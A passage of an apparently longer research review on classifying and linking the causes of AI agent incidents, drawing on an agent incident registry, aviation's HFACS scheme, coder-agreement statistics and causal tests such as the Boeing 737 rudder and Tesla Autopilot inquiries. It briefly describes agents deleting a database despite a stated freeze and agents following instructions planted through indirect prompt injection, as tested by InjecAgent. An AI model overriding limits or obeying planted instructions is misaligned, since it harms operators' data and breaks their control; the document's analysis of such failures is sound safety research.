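In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to code the mechanisms of agent failures using only public sources. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records, covering events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Every record includes at least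 one source and a word-for-word quotation from it. The researchers set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve supporting evidence.

A record in the registry may describe a single event, a campaign of attacks, or a weakness that a researcher demonstrated without harming anyone. The registry therefore records how each case came to light separately from whether anyone was harmed.

| How the case came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
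|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but the table shows that this share depends almost entirely on the mix of cases. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents were no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

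The mechanism fields are the most useful for linking incidents. Some describe the system's type (one of twelve, such as coding agent or browser agent), its vendor, its capabilities, and how independently it was acting. Others describe how the outcome came about, including what triggered the event and what followed. The triggers fall into eight families, among them indirect prompt injection, malicious components, and autonomous action with no adversary. Another field records the agent's role. The agent acted in 380 records, was the target in 69, and produced output that a person then acted on in 36. In the remaining two, someone had only elicited a response. Other fields cover safeguards, whether anyone bypassed them, and repairs.

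The trigger and the type of system have separate fields, so an analyst can link A with C by trigger (neither involved an adversary) and A with D by type (both involved coding agents). But "autonomous action with no adversary" is broad enough to also cover an agent that bought the wrong product by mistake, so it narrows the search for incidents like A and C without identifying their cause.

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to check which types of system one safety test leaves out. The test, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases, each pairing one of 62 attacks with one of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In every case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the test measures whether the agent follows it. The researchers matched the cases to the registry's twelve types of system and found 434 for enterprise assistants, 434 for browser agents, 186 for coding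 agents, and none for the other nine.

All 1,054 InjecAgent cases involve an attacker, so they test for failures like D. An agent could pass every one and still delete a database during a freeze. Testing for A or C would mean giving agents ordinary work, with no hostile text, under varied workloads, permissions and system states.

Not all of the registry's 92 failures with no adversary resemble A, but they show that this gap matters. According to Kumar and colleagues, only 38 of them involve generative systems in which the agent acted, but 34 of those 38 caused real harm. Another 44 involve non-generative machines operating in the physical world, which no test of a language-model agent would be expected to cover. The comparison also covers only one test suite, and other suites include different tasks.

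The registry has large gaps. The level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and the sources don't show how safeguards performed in 390 of them. The trigger is coded as "other" in 113. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, so a mechanism may appear common partly because that site likes to investigate it. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check can't measure agreement between coders. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

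### Coding more than the last act

Aviation has a well-developed method for coding causes that lie further back. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) describes a scheme, usually called HFACS, that Shappell and Wiegmann first developed from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. By 2000, analysts had applied it to about 1,000 military accidents. By estimates at the time, human error was at least partly responsible for 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, but Shappell and Wiegmann thought that blaming the crew explained very little.

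HFACS builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up like holes in slices of cheese. A coder begins with the last unsafe act and works backwards through three more levels. The right-hand column of this table applies the levels to report A, extended with invented details about the company.

| Level | Categories in HFACS | Possible finding for report A |
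|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | The agent deleted the database despite the freeze |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Mental and physical state, physical and mental limits, poor coordination, lack of personal readiness | The agent had broad write access and needed no confirmation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | A manager knew that the agent had ignored an earlier freeze but left its access unchanged |
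| Organisational influences | Management of resources, organisational climate, operational processes | The company shortened testing to meet a launch date |

Layered codes can link accidents that look unrelated from the crew's actions alone. Suppose one pilot misjudges altitude at night and another applies the wrong emergency procedure. Their unsafe acts have different codes. But if both pilots had flown too few hours because their organisation had cut its training budget, the accidents share a code at the top level, and restoring the training could make both kinds of accident less likely. A database that recorded only the pilots' errors would not show this link.

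The distinction between errors and violations could also be useful for AI. In HFACS, an error is an action that fails to achieve what the person intended, while a violation is a wilful disregard of the rules. A coder who finds a routine violation must also look for the supervisors who tolerated it. An agent that misreads a freeze is closer to making an error, while one that understands the freeze but carries on is closer to committing a violation. The comparison is loose because an agent's account of its own intentions is unreliable. But an operator who watches an agent ignore minor limits for months and does nothing is in much the same position as a supervisor who tolerates routine violations.

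Ezell and colleagues' framework traces the chain of causes behind the final error, like HFACS, which they cite as an example from aviation. Its list of causes covers developers' technical choices in detail but has no codes for management decisions such as a shortened test schedule. Such codes would be easy to add but much harder to find evidence for. Air accident investigators can question supervisors and examine training records, while most AI incident records come from journalists who have done neither. The codes for management decisions would also need to be specific, since "inadequate supervision" could apply to almost any AI incident.

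The next table compares how the schemes would probably code the invented reports. It leaves out GMF because GMF's coders can create new codes, so the links would depend on which codes they created.

| Scheme | A: database deleted despite freeze | C: archive emptied | D: database deleted after planted instructions | Likely links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Same as A | Human, intentional, after deployment | A with C, and with many unrelated incidents |
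| Li and colleagues | Failure to comply with contextual norms | Same as A | Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | A with C, and with chatbots that produce gibberish |
| Ezell and colleagues | Wrong priority among goals, if logs confirm it | Same as A, if logs confirm it | Information environment open to malicious inputs | A with C, if the logs survive |
| Kumar and colleagues | No adversary; coding agent | No adversary; enterprise assistant | Indirect prompt injection; coding agent | A with C by trigger, A with D by type of system |
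| Levels adapted from HFACS | Limit overridden; broad access, no confirmation | Same as A | Planted instructions followed; broad access, no confirmation | A with C by act, all three by preconditions |

### Turning codes into links

To search a large database, an analyst needs a rule for deciding when two sets of codes are similar enough to investigate. Suppose a coder gives incidents A and C the same three codes: "stated limit overridden", "broad write access" and "no confirmation step". Incident D has the last two, but has "planted instructions followed" instead of "stated limit overridden".

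The simplest measure is plain overlap, the number of codes two incidents share divided by the number of different codes in either. A and C share all three of their codes, so their overlap is 1.0. A and D share two codes out of four, so their overlap is 0.5.

A score of 0.5 seems high for two incidents with different triggers. It comes entirely from codes that would fit many agent incidents, since agents often have broad access and often act without asking. An analyst can reduce the influence of such codes by giving each code a weight, w:

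weighted overlap = (sum of w over shared codes) / (sum of w over all codes in either incident)

If the two distinctive codes, "stated limit overridden" and "planted instructions followed", each have a weight of 3 and the two common codes each have a weight of 0.5, the overlap between A and C stays at 1.0 because they still share every code. A and D share a weight of 1 out of a total of 7, so their overlap falls to 0.14.

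| Pair | Shared codes | Plain overlap | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | All three | 3/3 = 1.0 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| A and D | Broad write access, no confirmation step | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| C and D | Broad write access, no confirmation step | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

These weights are invented, but an analyst could calculate real ones from how rare each code is, as Norén and colleagues did for drugs and reactions. Their basic formula gives a weight of 3 to a code that appears in 12.5% of incidents, and 0.5 to one that appears in about 71%.

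The benefit grows with the size of the database. Suppose 80 agent incidents all have both common codes, and each also has one of eight distinctive codes, with ten incidents per distinctive code. Every pair then has a plain overlap of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would link all 3,160 pairs. With the weights above, the same threshold would link only the 360 pairs that share a distinctive code. An analyst could then read through eight groups of ten incidents instead of one group of 80.

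However, weighting also plays down the missing confirmation step, the one gap whose repair could have stopped A, C and D. Its code has one of the lowest weights because the gap is so common. Rarity weights are therefore useful for finding an unusual fault in a model's behaviour, but they can mislead someone looking for the most useful safeguard.

An operator choosing what to fix first can count how many incidents have each code. "No confirmation step" and "broad write access" appear in all three incidents, "stated limit overridden" in two, and "planted instructions followed" in one. An analyst could also set the weights to suit the repair being considered. If only "no confirmation step" counts, every pair scores 1.0. If only the two distinctive codes count, A and C score 1.0 with each other, and D scores zero with both. Whichever weights the analyst uses, the search results should list the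 codes that two incidents share, because a single score doesn't show them.

Incidents with the same code may also need different fixes. "Broad write access" fits both the coding agent in A and the email assistant in C, but a different company would have to change the permissions in each case.

Missing information can also distort the scores. If the report on C doesn't mention whether the assistant asked for confirmation, a coder may leave that code out. The omission would then count as a difference between the incidents, and the plain overlap between A and C would drop from 1.0 to 0.67. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by marking such fields as unknown, so that an analyst can compare only the codes whose presence or absence is clear for both incidents.

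This helps less with the link between A and D, which depends on details about permissions and safeguards that public sources seldom provide. If neither report described the agent's access or any confirmation step, a coder could record only that A's agent overrode a limit and that D's followed planted instructions. The two incidents would then have zero overlap under any weights, although the same confirmation step could have saved both databases.

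## How far cause labels can be trusted

A link between two incidents is only as reliable as the cause codes behind it. Coders make mistakes, and their codes can seldom be checked against the true cause because outsiders rarely learn it. Researchers therefore usually measure whether two people who code the same incidents separately choose the same codes, which is easier to determine.

### Agreement beyond chance

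Suppose two coders read 100 incidents, and each marks ten as cases where a system overrode a stated limit. Five incidents are marked by both. The coders agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, which is 90% of the incidents. But two people who each marked ten incidents at random would agree on about 82%, because both would leave most incidents unmarked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

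κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each coder had marked 50 incidents and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

If each incident has one correct cause code and two coders disagree on 30% of incidents, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. Even high agreement doesn't show that the codes are correct, because both coders can make the same mistake. For example, two coders who read about the Coco delivery robot in Chicago might both guess that it failed to detect glass, even if the actual cause was brake failure.

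Coders can also agree with their own earlier judgments while other experts disagree with them. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013) had a physician and a pharmacist search hospital records for harm caused by medication. When the pair reviewed 25 patients again a year later, their findings largely agreed with their earlier ones (kappa 0.74). A second pair trained in the same method agreed with the first pair much less (kappa 0.24).

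### Documented causes and press accounts

Coders agree well when engineers have already found the cause. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, two researchers coded 150 production failures, each with a documented root cause analysis, and reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences. Newcomers using the same list of causes would probably agree less. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 31 internal incidents that engineers labelled twice, but the list had only four broad causes, such as "infrastructure failures" and "operational failures".

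Agreement is lower for public accounts. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. On a random sample of 150, before the coders discussed their differences, agreement on the main failure was 0.67 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so the researchers treat every finding about failures as provisional. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper from malicious use, which depends on what the user intended.

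These studies used different lists, coders and rules about discussion, so the press may not account for the whole gap. A fairer test is whether the same coders, reading the same texts, agree less about causes than about harms. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on both, as did the Dutch hospital study and *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which coded online articles about fairness in AI software.

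| Study | Texts | Agreement on harm | Agreement on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Public accounts of incidents | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* | Articles about unfair AI software | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Klopotowska and colleagues | Hospital records | 0.85 | 0.19 |

Agreement on causes is lower in all three. The first gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the third is very large, even though those experts had laboratory results and medication lists rather than newspaper articles. Inferring a cause seems to be hard whatever the source. Press accounts make the problem worse mainly because coders who rely on them have to infer causes so often. A direct test would be to code incidents from early news stories and compare the codes with the analyses that companies later published.

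Language models have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained two models to label each incident from five news summaries, and also tested models without this training. The best model at identifying whether an AI system or a person was the cause was one of the two they trained, with an accuracy of 0.82 but an F1 score of only 0.54. F1 combines precision and recall, so a model scores well on a label only if it finds most of the true cases without adding many false ones.

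The gap between the two scores suggests that the model did much better on the common label than on the rare one. If the AI system was the cause in 80% of incidents, a program that always answered "AI" would have an accuracy of 0.80 and an average F1 of 0.44 across the two labels, not far below the best model's scores.

A language model drafted the labels used to train and test these models, and experts then reviewed them. Pairs of experts agreed with a kappa of 0.74, but if both left the same mistake in the draft, that counted as agreement.

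### Aviation's experience

Aviation has tested its cause codes much more thoroughly, with mixed results. The US military's version of HFACS, the four-level scheme for human error in accidents, adds 147 detailed codes. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) had 123 naval aviators training as safety officers apply this version to one of two real accidents.

The aviators agreed more about which codes did not apply than about which did. Of the codes that a majority rejected, 72% reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement in the aeroplane accident and 88% in the helicopter accident. No code that a majority applied reached it in either accident. Two experts had also coded the accidents, and the aviators matched them more often than chance on only 6 of the 21 codes the experts chose for the aeroplane accident and 9 of the 26 for the helicopter accident.

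Most codes on a long list don't apply to any given accident, so coders can achieve high overall agreement by leaving the same boxes empty. This became a point of dispute over HFACS, a system for coding the human factors in accidents. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that only six of the papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those six found HFACS unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents for this reason.

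Shappell, who helped create HFACS, answered that it is meant to sort causes that investigators have already found. Some of the critical studies had asked people to find the causes as well, and the military's detailed codes were not part of the original scheme. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), which Shappell co-wrote, supports his answer. In that study, 125 trained professionals reliably sorted 95 causes from industrial accidents. But in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists coded findings from 14 incident reports, and agreement was low in both groups.

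Shappell's distinction between finding causes and sorting them is good, but it gives us reason to trust the cause labels in AI databases less, because the coders usually have to do both, often from a newspaper article.

### Judging one case at a time

Drug safety specialists commonly use two methods to decide whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. In the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an assessor weighs the whole case and chooses one of six categories, such as "certain", "possible" or "unassessable". With the Naranjo scale, the assessor answers ten questions, including whether something else could have caused the reaction, and adds up points for the answers. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

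A fixed questionnaire doesn't always produce more agreement than open judgement. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports a kappa of 0.45 for seven assessors who applied the Naranjo scale to 40 cases, and introduces a flowchart meant to improve on that scale. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the flowchart with the WHO-UMC system on 48 cases. Four experienced assessors reached a kappa of 0.61 with the WHO-UMC system and 0.27 with the flowchart. With both methods, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

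Practice and discussion can raise agreement a good deal. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, three experts missed their target kappa of 0.50 in a first trial. After discussing how to read the criteria, they reached 0.76 in the main study. The higher kappa doesn't show whether they became more accurate or learned to make the same choices in doubtful cases.

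The latest attempt to automate the Naranjo scale is MARCA, which Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) describe in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. Four AI agents gather and interpret evidence about a case, and a junior human assessor turns their notes into scores. Across 1,562 drug-reaction pairs, the final category matched the experts' category 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59.

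Raw agreement can be misleading on individual questions. On whether the reaction followed the drug, the two sides agreed 96.8% of the time but kappa was only 0.49, largely because reports rarely gave treatment dates and both sides scored zero when dates were missing. On whether there were alternative causes, which is the question closest to the one an incident coder faces, agreement was 85.4% and kappa was 0.27. Even these figures may be too high, because a junior assessor also made the first assessment for the expert side. The experts rated more than 99% of the pairs "doubtful" or "possible", and none "definite".

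### When a cause is rare

When a cause is rare, most of the incidents labeled with it may not have it, even if the coder judges nearly every incident correctly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 incidents (2%) have a particular cause. A coder labels 80% of these, or 160, but also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. The coder has judged almost 95% of all the incidents correctly, but only 160 of the 650 labeled incidents, about 25%, have the cause.

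Links are less reliable than labels, because a link is correct only if both incidents have the cause. The 650 labelled incidents form 210,925 pairs, but both incidents have the cause in only 12,720 of these, about 6%. These errors would be hard to detect from raw agreement, because two independent coders with these error rates would agree on 90% of incidents. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be just 0.18.

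Reducing false labels raises the share of correct labels much more than finding the remaining true cases does. If the coder found all 200 true cases, the share would rise only from 25% to 29%. If the coder wrongly labelled 1% of the other incidents rather than 5%, the share would rise to 62%.

A second check can remove false labels with little extra work. Another coder with the same error rates could reread the 650 labelled incidents, mixed with some unlabelled ones to hide the first coder's choices. The analyst would then keep the label only where both coders apply it. The check removes fewer false labels if the coders tend to make the same mistakes.

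| Procedure | Incidents that keep the label | Incidents that have the cause | Correct labels | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 650 | 160 | 25% | 6% |
| Second coder with independent errors | 153 | 128 | 84% | 70% |
| Second coder who repeats half of the false labels | 373 | 128 | 34% | 12% |
| Second coder who accepts every label | 650 | 160 | 25% | 6% |

An independent check raises the share of true pairs from 6% to 70% but loses 32 more true cases. Most of that gain disappears if the second coder repeats half of the false labels, which could easily happen when both coders read the same misleading article. Two language models may also share errors. Allmendinger and colleagues had a second model independently label a 10% sample of their incidents. It agreed with the first model on the type of harm with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, but both were versions of Claude. The best second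 check uses different evidence, such as a court filing or the system's logs, as well as a different coder.

Researchers also need to measure reliability separately for rare codes. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents, had a category that covered 5.7% of its records. A random sample of 100 would have contained about six examples, too few for a useful kappa, so half of the sample came from records that a first coder had already placed in the category. For a cause present in 2% of incidents, a random sample of 100 would contain about two examples. The kappa from a sample enriched with likely examples doesn't apply to the whole database, but it does test whether coders can recognise the cause.

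Even with a single coder, a labelled incident is about 12 times as likely to have the cause as one picked at random. This makes the label useful for choosing which 650 records to read, but not reliable enough to support a claim that all 650 incidents share a cause.

### Accidents with no single root cause

Nancy Leveson and other writers on systems safety object to the search for a root cause. They argue that accidents in complex systems often arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, and that investigators choose, to some extent, where to stop and name "the" cause.

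*Compound AI System Reliability* describes a system that searched documents and wrote answers from them. After engineers rebuilt its index, the search began to return many irrelevant documents, and the system wrote fluent but wrong answers for eleven days. Every component passed its own checks, so no monitor raised an alarm.

The objection is strong against databases that allow only one cause per incident. Jiao and colleagues coded a case in which a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The main failure was the detector's unreliability. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded, but their counts leave out this missing check. A search for incidents that a confirmation step would have prevented would therefore miss the case.

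Incidents that share a cause can also have other causes. Engineers could have caught the bad search results by checking whether the documents were relevant, and the same check might prevent similar failures.

People may still disagree about what would have helped. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 drug reactions had been avoidable, and their overall kappa was 0.31. Defining a cause by its remedy clarifies such disagreements but doesn't settle them. To settle one, somebody may have to make the change and see whether the failure stops.

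### Causes that fit almost everything

Another complaint is that cause codes link everything, because almost any incident can be blamed on "poor oversight". O'Connor's results partly support this. For both the aeroplane and the helicopter accident, "Leadership oversight inadequate" was among the few codes on which the aviators matched the experts more often than chance. A link between the two accidents based on this code would therefore look reliable, but a safety officer would learn very little from it about what to change.

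Vague codes may improve a study's kappa, because coders can agree more easily on one of four broad causes than on which of 147 detailed codes apply. Database maintainers who cared only about agreement would therefore have an incentive to use vaguer codes, which would make their list less useful. Researchers should report how many incidents each code covers alongside its kappa.

General causes are still useful. If a regulator finds that companies repeatedly gave agents new powers without anyone reviewing the decision, it can require a review, whatever each agent did wrong. "Nobody reviewed the agent's access before launch" is a better code than "poor oversight" because a company can carry out a review and a coder can look for evidence of one.

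### The case for grouping by harm

Coders seem to agree more about harms than about causes, so grouping incidents by harm may look safer. A reporter can see that a database is gone or a pedestrian is injured, while the reason may stay in dispute for years. Besides the three comparisons above, Allmendinger and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 between their main model and a human coder on 100 incidents, across labels for the type of harm, who suffered it and which companies were involved.

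This argument is right for many purposes. Someone who wants to know who is getting hurt, or whether a company warned investors about a kind of harm, doesn't need a contested cause label. It also makes sense for a public database to sort incidents mainly by harm and add causes as labels that editors can revise.

Agreement about harm doesn't make harm a good guide to repairs. Coders would readily agree on the loss in reports A and D, but their agreement would not show that the two deletions had different triggers.

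Harm can also be hard to observe. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a harm to the individual child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents. When it was unclear from an account whether harm had fully occurred, they recorded whether a serious outcome was plausible, and agreement on that judgement was only 0.58. Near misses are even harder to group by harm. An agent that tries to delete a database and fails for lack of permission causes no loss, but it may have the same fault as the agent in report A.

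## Testing whether incidents share a cause

Coders may agree that two incidents share a cause and still be wrong. A better check than agreement is to look for evidence against the link. If one change would have made both incidents less likely, an investigator may be able to make that change, or a similar one, and see what happens. Air accident investigators, a road safety regulator and software developers have tried versions of this.

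### The Boeing 737 rudder

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right while approaching Colorado Springs and dived into a park, killing all 25 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 21 months without finding a conclusive explanation. According to the NTSB's amended report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), the two main causes investigators suspected in 1992 were a fault in the system that turns the aircraft's nose left or right and a rotor, a violent rolling wind that can form near mountains.

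The flight recorder stored only airspeed, altitude, heading, vertical acceleration and radio use. Without data on roll or rudder position, investigators couldn't tell whether the aircraft had simply rolled or the rudder had first swung the nose to the side.

Investigators did have one promising lead from July 1992, when another United captain felt a rudder pedal jam during a check on the ground in Chicago. Tests showed that the hydraulic unit from his aircraft could move the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. But when investigators checked the valve from flight 585, they found that its parts fitted together in a way that ruled out this kind of reversal. They were right, but the valve could also reverse in another way that nobody knew about yet.

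Two later events reopened the question. USAir flight 427, also a 737, crashed near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, on 8 September 1994. On 9 June 1996, Eastwind flight 517 suddenly turned and rolled near Richmond, Virginia, but its pilots regained control and landed. This gave investigators an undamaged valve and a crew who could describe what had happened, neither of which they had for flight 585. The Eastwind pilots consistently recalled the captain pressing very hard on the rudder pedal.

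The valve has two slides, one inside the other, in a fixed housing. Pressing a pedal moves the slides, which direct hydraulic fluid to push the rudder. If the outer slide jams against the housing, the inner slide is supposed to cancel its effect. In 1996, investigators chilled the USAir unit to about −40°F and injected fluid at 170°F. The outer slide jammed briefly, but a new unit worked normally in the same test.

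Boeing engineers studied the data and then deliberately jammed the outer slide of another unit. They found that a hard push on the pedal could bend the linkages inside the unit, letting the inner slide travel too far and sending the rudder the wrong way. Investigators then measured how far from neutral the outer slide had to jam before the rudder would stall or reverse.

| Unit | Jam position that caused a stall or reversal, extend direction | Jam position that caused a stall or reversal, retract direction |
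|---|---|---|
| New unit | 38% of full travel | 54% of full travel |
| USAir 427 | 12% | 41% |
| Eastwind 517 | 17% | 30% |

Both units from the aircraft that had lost control were more vulnerable than the new unit in both directions. This supports the link, but testing only one new unit gives little evidence of how much normal units vary.

Fire and the recovery work had damaged flight 585's valve too badly for investigators to run the same test, so they simulated the flight instead. A simulation with a reversed rudder matched the recorded heading to within one degree, but so did other simulations. A pilot turning the control wheel with no rudder movement, or a strong enough wind rotor, would also fit the heading data.

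The NTSB therefore had to reject these alternatives for other reasons. The control wheel explanation required the pilots to fly into the ground when a simple correction would have saved them. The wind explanation, which Boeing favoured, required a rotor turning at about 1.8 radians per second, 36 times the rate of the strongest rotor documented in the area. The recorder also showed none of the pressure changes that a rotor should have produced.

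In March 1999, the NTSB named a rudder malfunction as the most likely cause of all three events, and it revised the finding for flight 585 two years later. The words "most likely" are justified because none of the three valves had physical signs of a jam. Investigators showed that a valve could jam without leaving a mark, but only at temperature differences that an airliner would not normally encounter.

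A redesign could test the link further. The NTSB expected changes to the rudder system to prevent such reversals, according to findings reproduced by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022). However, the original upsets were so rare that a few years without one would prove little. Three occurred in just over five years. At that rate, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in the next five years without any repair.

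### Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry after 11 reported crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Because all 11 crashes happened at such scenes, a plausible shared cause was that the software had trouble recognising flashing lights. Tesla had released an update to improve Autopilot's detection of emergency lights in the dark, and NHTSA asked for details.

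The crash data pointed to a broader problem. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes. Investigators had added six to the original set and removed one in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic with its lights off. In crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all 11 cars had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of these cars had given no warning about the driver's attention before the final minute, and four of those nine gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

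Most drivers seemed to be doing what the system required while paying too little attention to the road. If this was the cause, it should have produced crashes into other obstacles too. Investigators closely reviewed 191 further crashes and set aside 85 that had outside causes or too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all.

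By August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally turned off automatic steering while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
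| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: cause could not be determined | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |

Investigators excluded 377 crashes, or 39%. A program that linked every crash involving the same product and feature would have kept them all.

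The frontal crashes provide the best evidence of inattention. In 59 of the 109 with suitable data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those 59 it was visible for at least ten. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and concluded that Tesla was unusual in combining broad driving capabilities with weak checks on the driver. This comparison is useful because the suspected cause differs between the systems, though Tesla's cars and drivers may also differ from the others in other ways.

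NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash counts, because companies learn about crashes in different ways. Tesla's data mostly covers crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change Autopilot's controls and warnings, conceding that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In April 2024, on the day it published its crash analysis, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The agency's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. Owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

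By 28 January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99%, but it doesn't show whether the remedy made the cars safer. The 20 later crashes don't show that the remedy failed, since it could have made crashes less likely without preventing them all. To tell whether it did, the regulator would need to know how far people had driven with Autopilot before and after the change.

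The repairs also give reason to doubt how much the three main groups had in common. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed updates that the company had released outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning. A driver who pays closer attention has more time to avoid a stopped fire engine, but may have little time to react once a car has lost its grip. The frontal crashes and the loss-of-grip crashes may therefore have only a weak shared cause, even though the same inquiry covered both.

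A separate inquiry into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system illustrates the same test on a smaller scale. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns the system's suspected failure to detect that the car's view of the road had deteriorated and to warn the driver. NHTSA advanced the investigation in March 2026. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that a Tesla update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes linked to the system. Judged by that update, at most those three share a cause, even though all nine look alike.

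### One patch, one bug

Software developers can test a link more directly, because they can change a program and run it again. They often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until some crash it. Thousands of those inputs may trigger the same bug. The usual standard is that two crashes come from one bug if a single patch stops both.

The patch used to test for a shared cause has to be minimal. If a developer fixes five bugs in one update, crashes from all five will disappear together, even though they had different causes. *FuzzerAid* (2022), a method for grouping crashes, also treats crashes as having the same cause if one minimal patch fixes them all.

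Applying patches to every crash takes a lot of work, so developers often use automatic shortcuts. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) tested two of them on cxxfilt, a small programming tool whose developers had since fixed most of the bugs. The researchers built 812 successive versions, ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each one to see which change stopped each crash, and found nine separate fixes.

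One shortcut compares which parts of the code ran. It counts a crash as new if the crash used a path that no earlier crash had used, or skipped one that every earlier crash had used. The other shortcut compares stack traces, which list the functions that were active when the program crashed. The researchers used the three most recent functions in each trace.

| Method | Apparent bugs | Apparent bugs per real bug |
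|---|---|---|
| Code paths | 57,044 | More than 6,300 |
| Three most recent functions | 595 | 66 |
| Patches | 9 | 1 |

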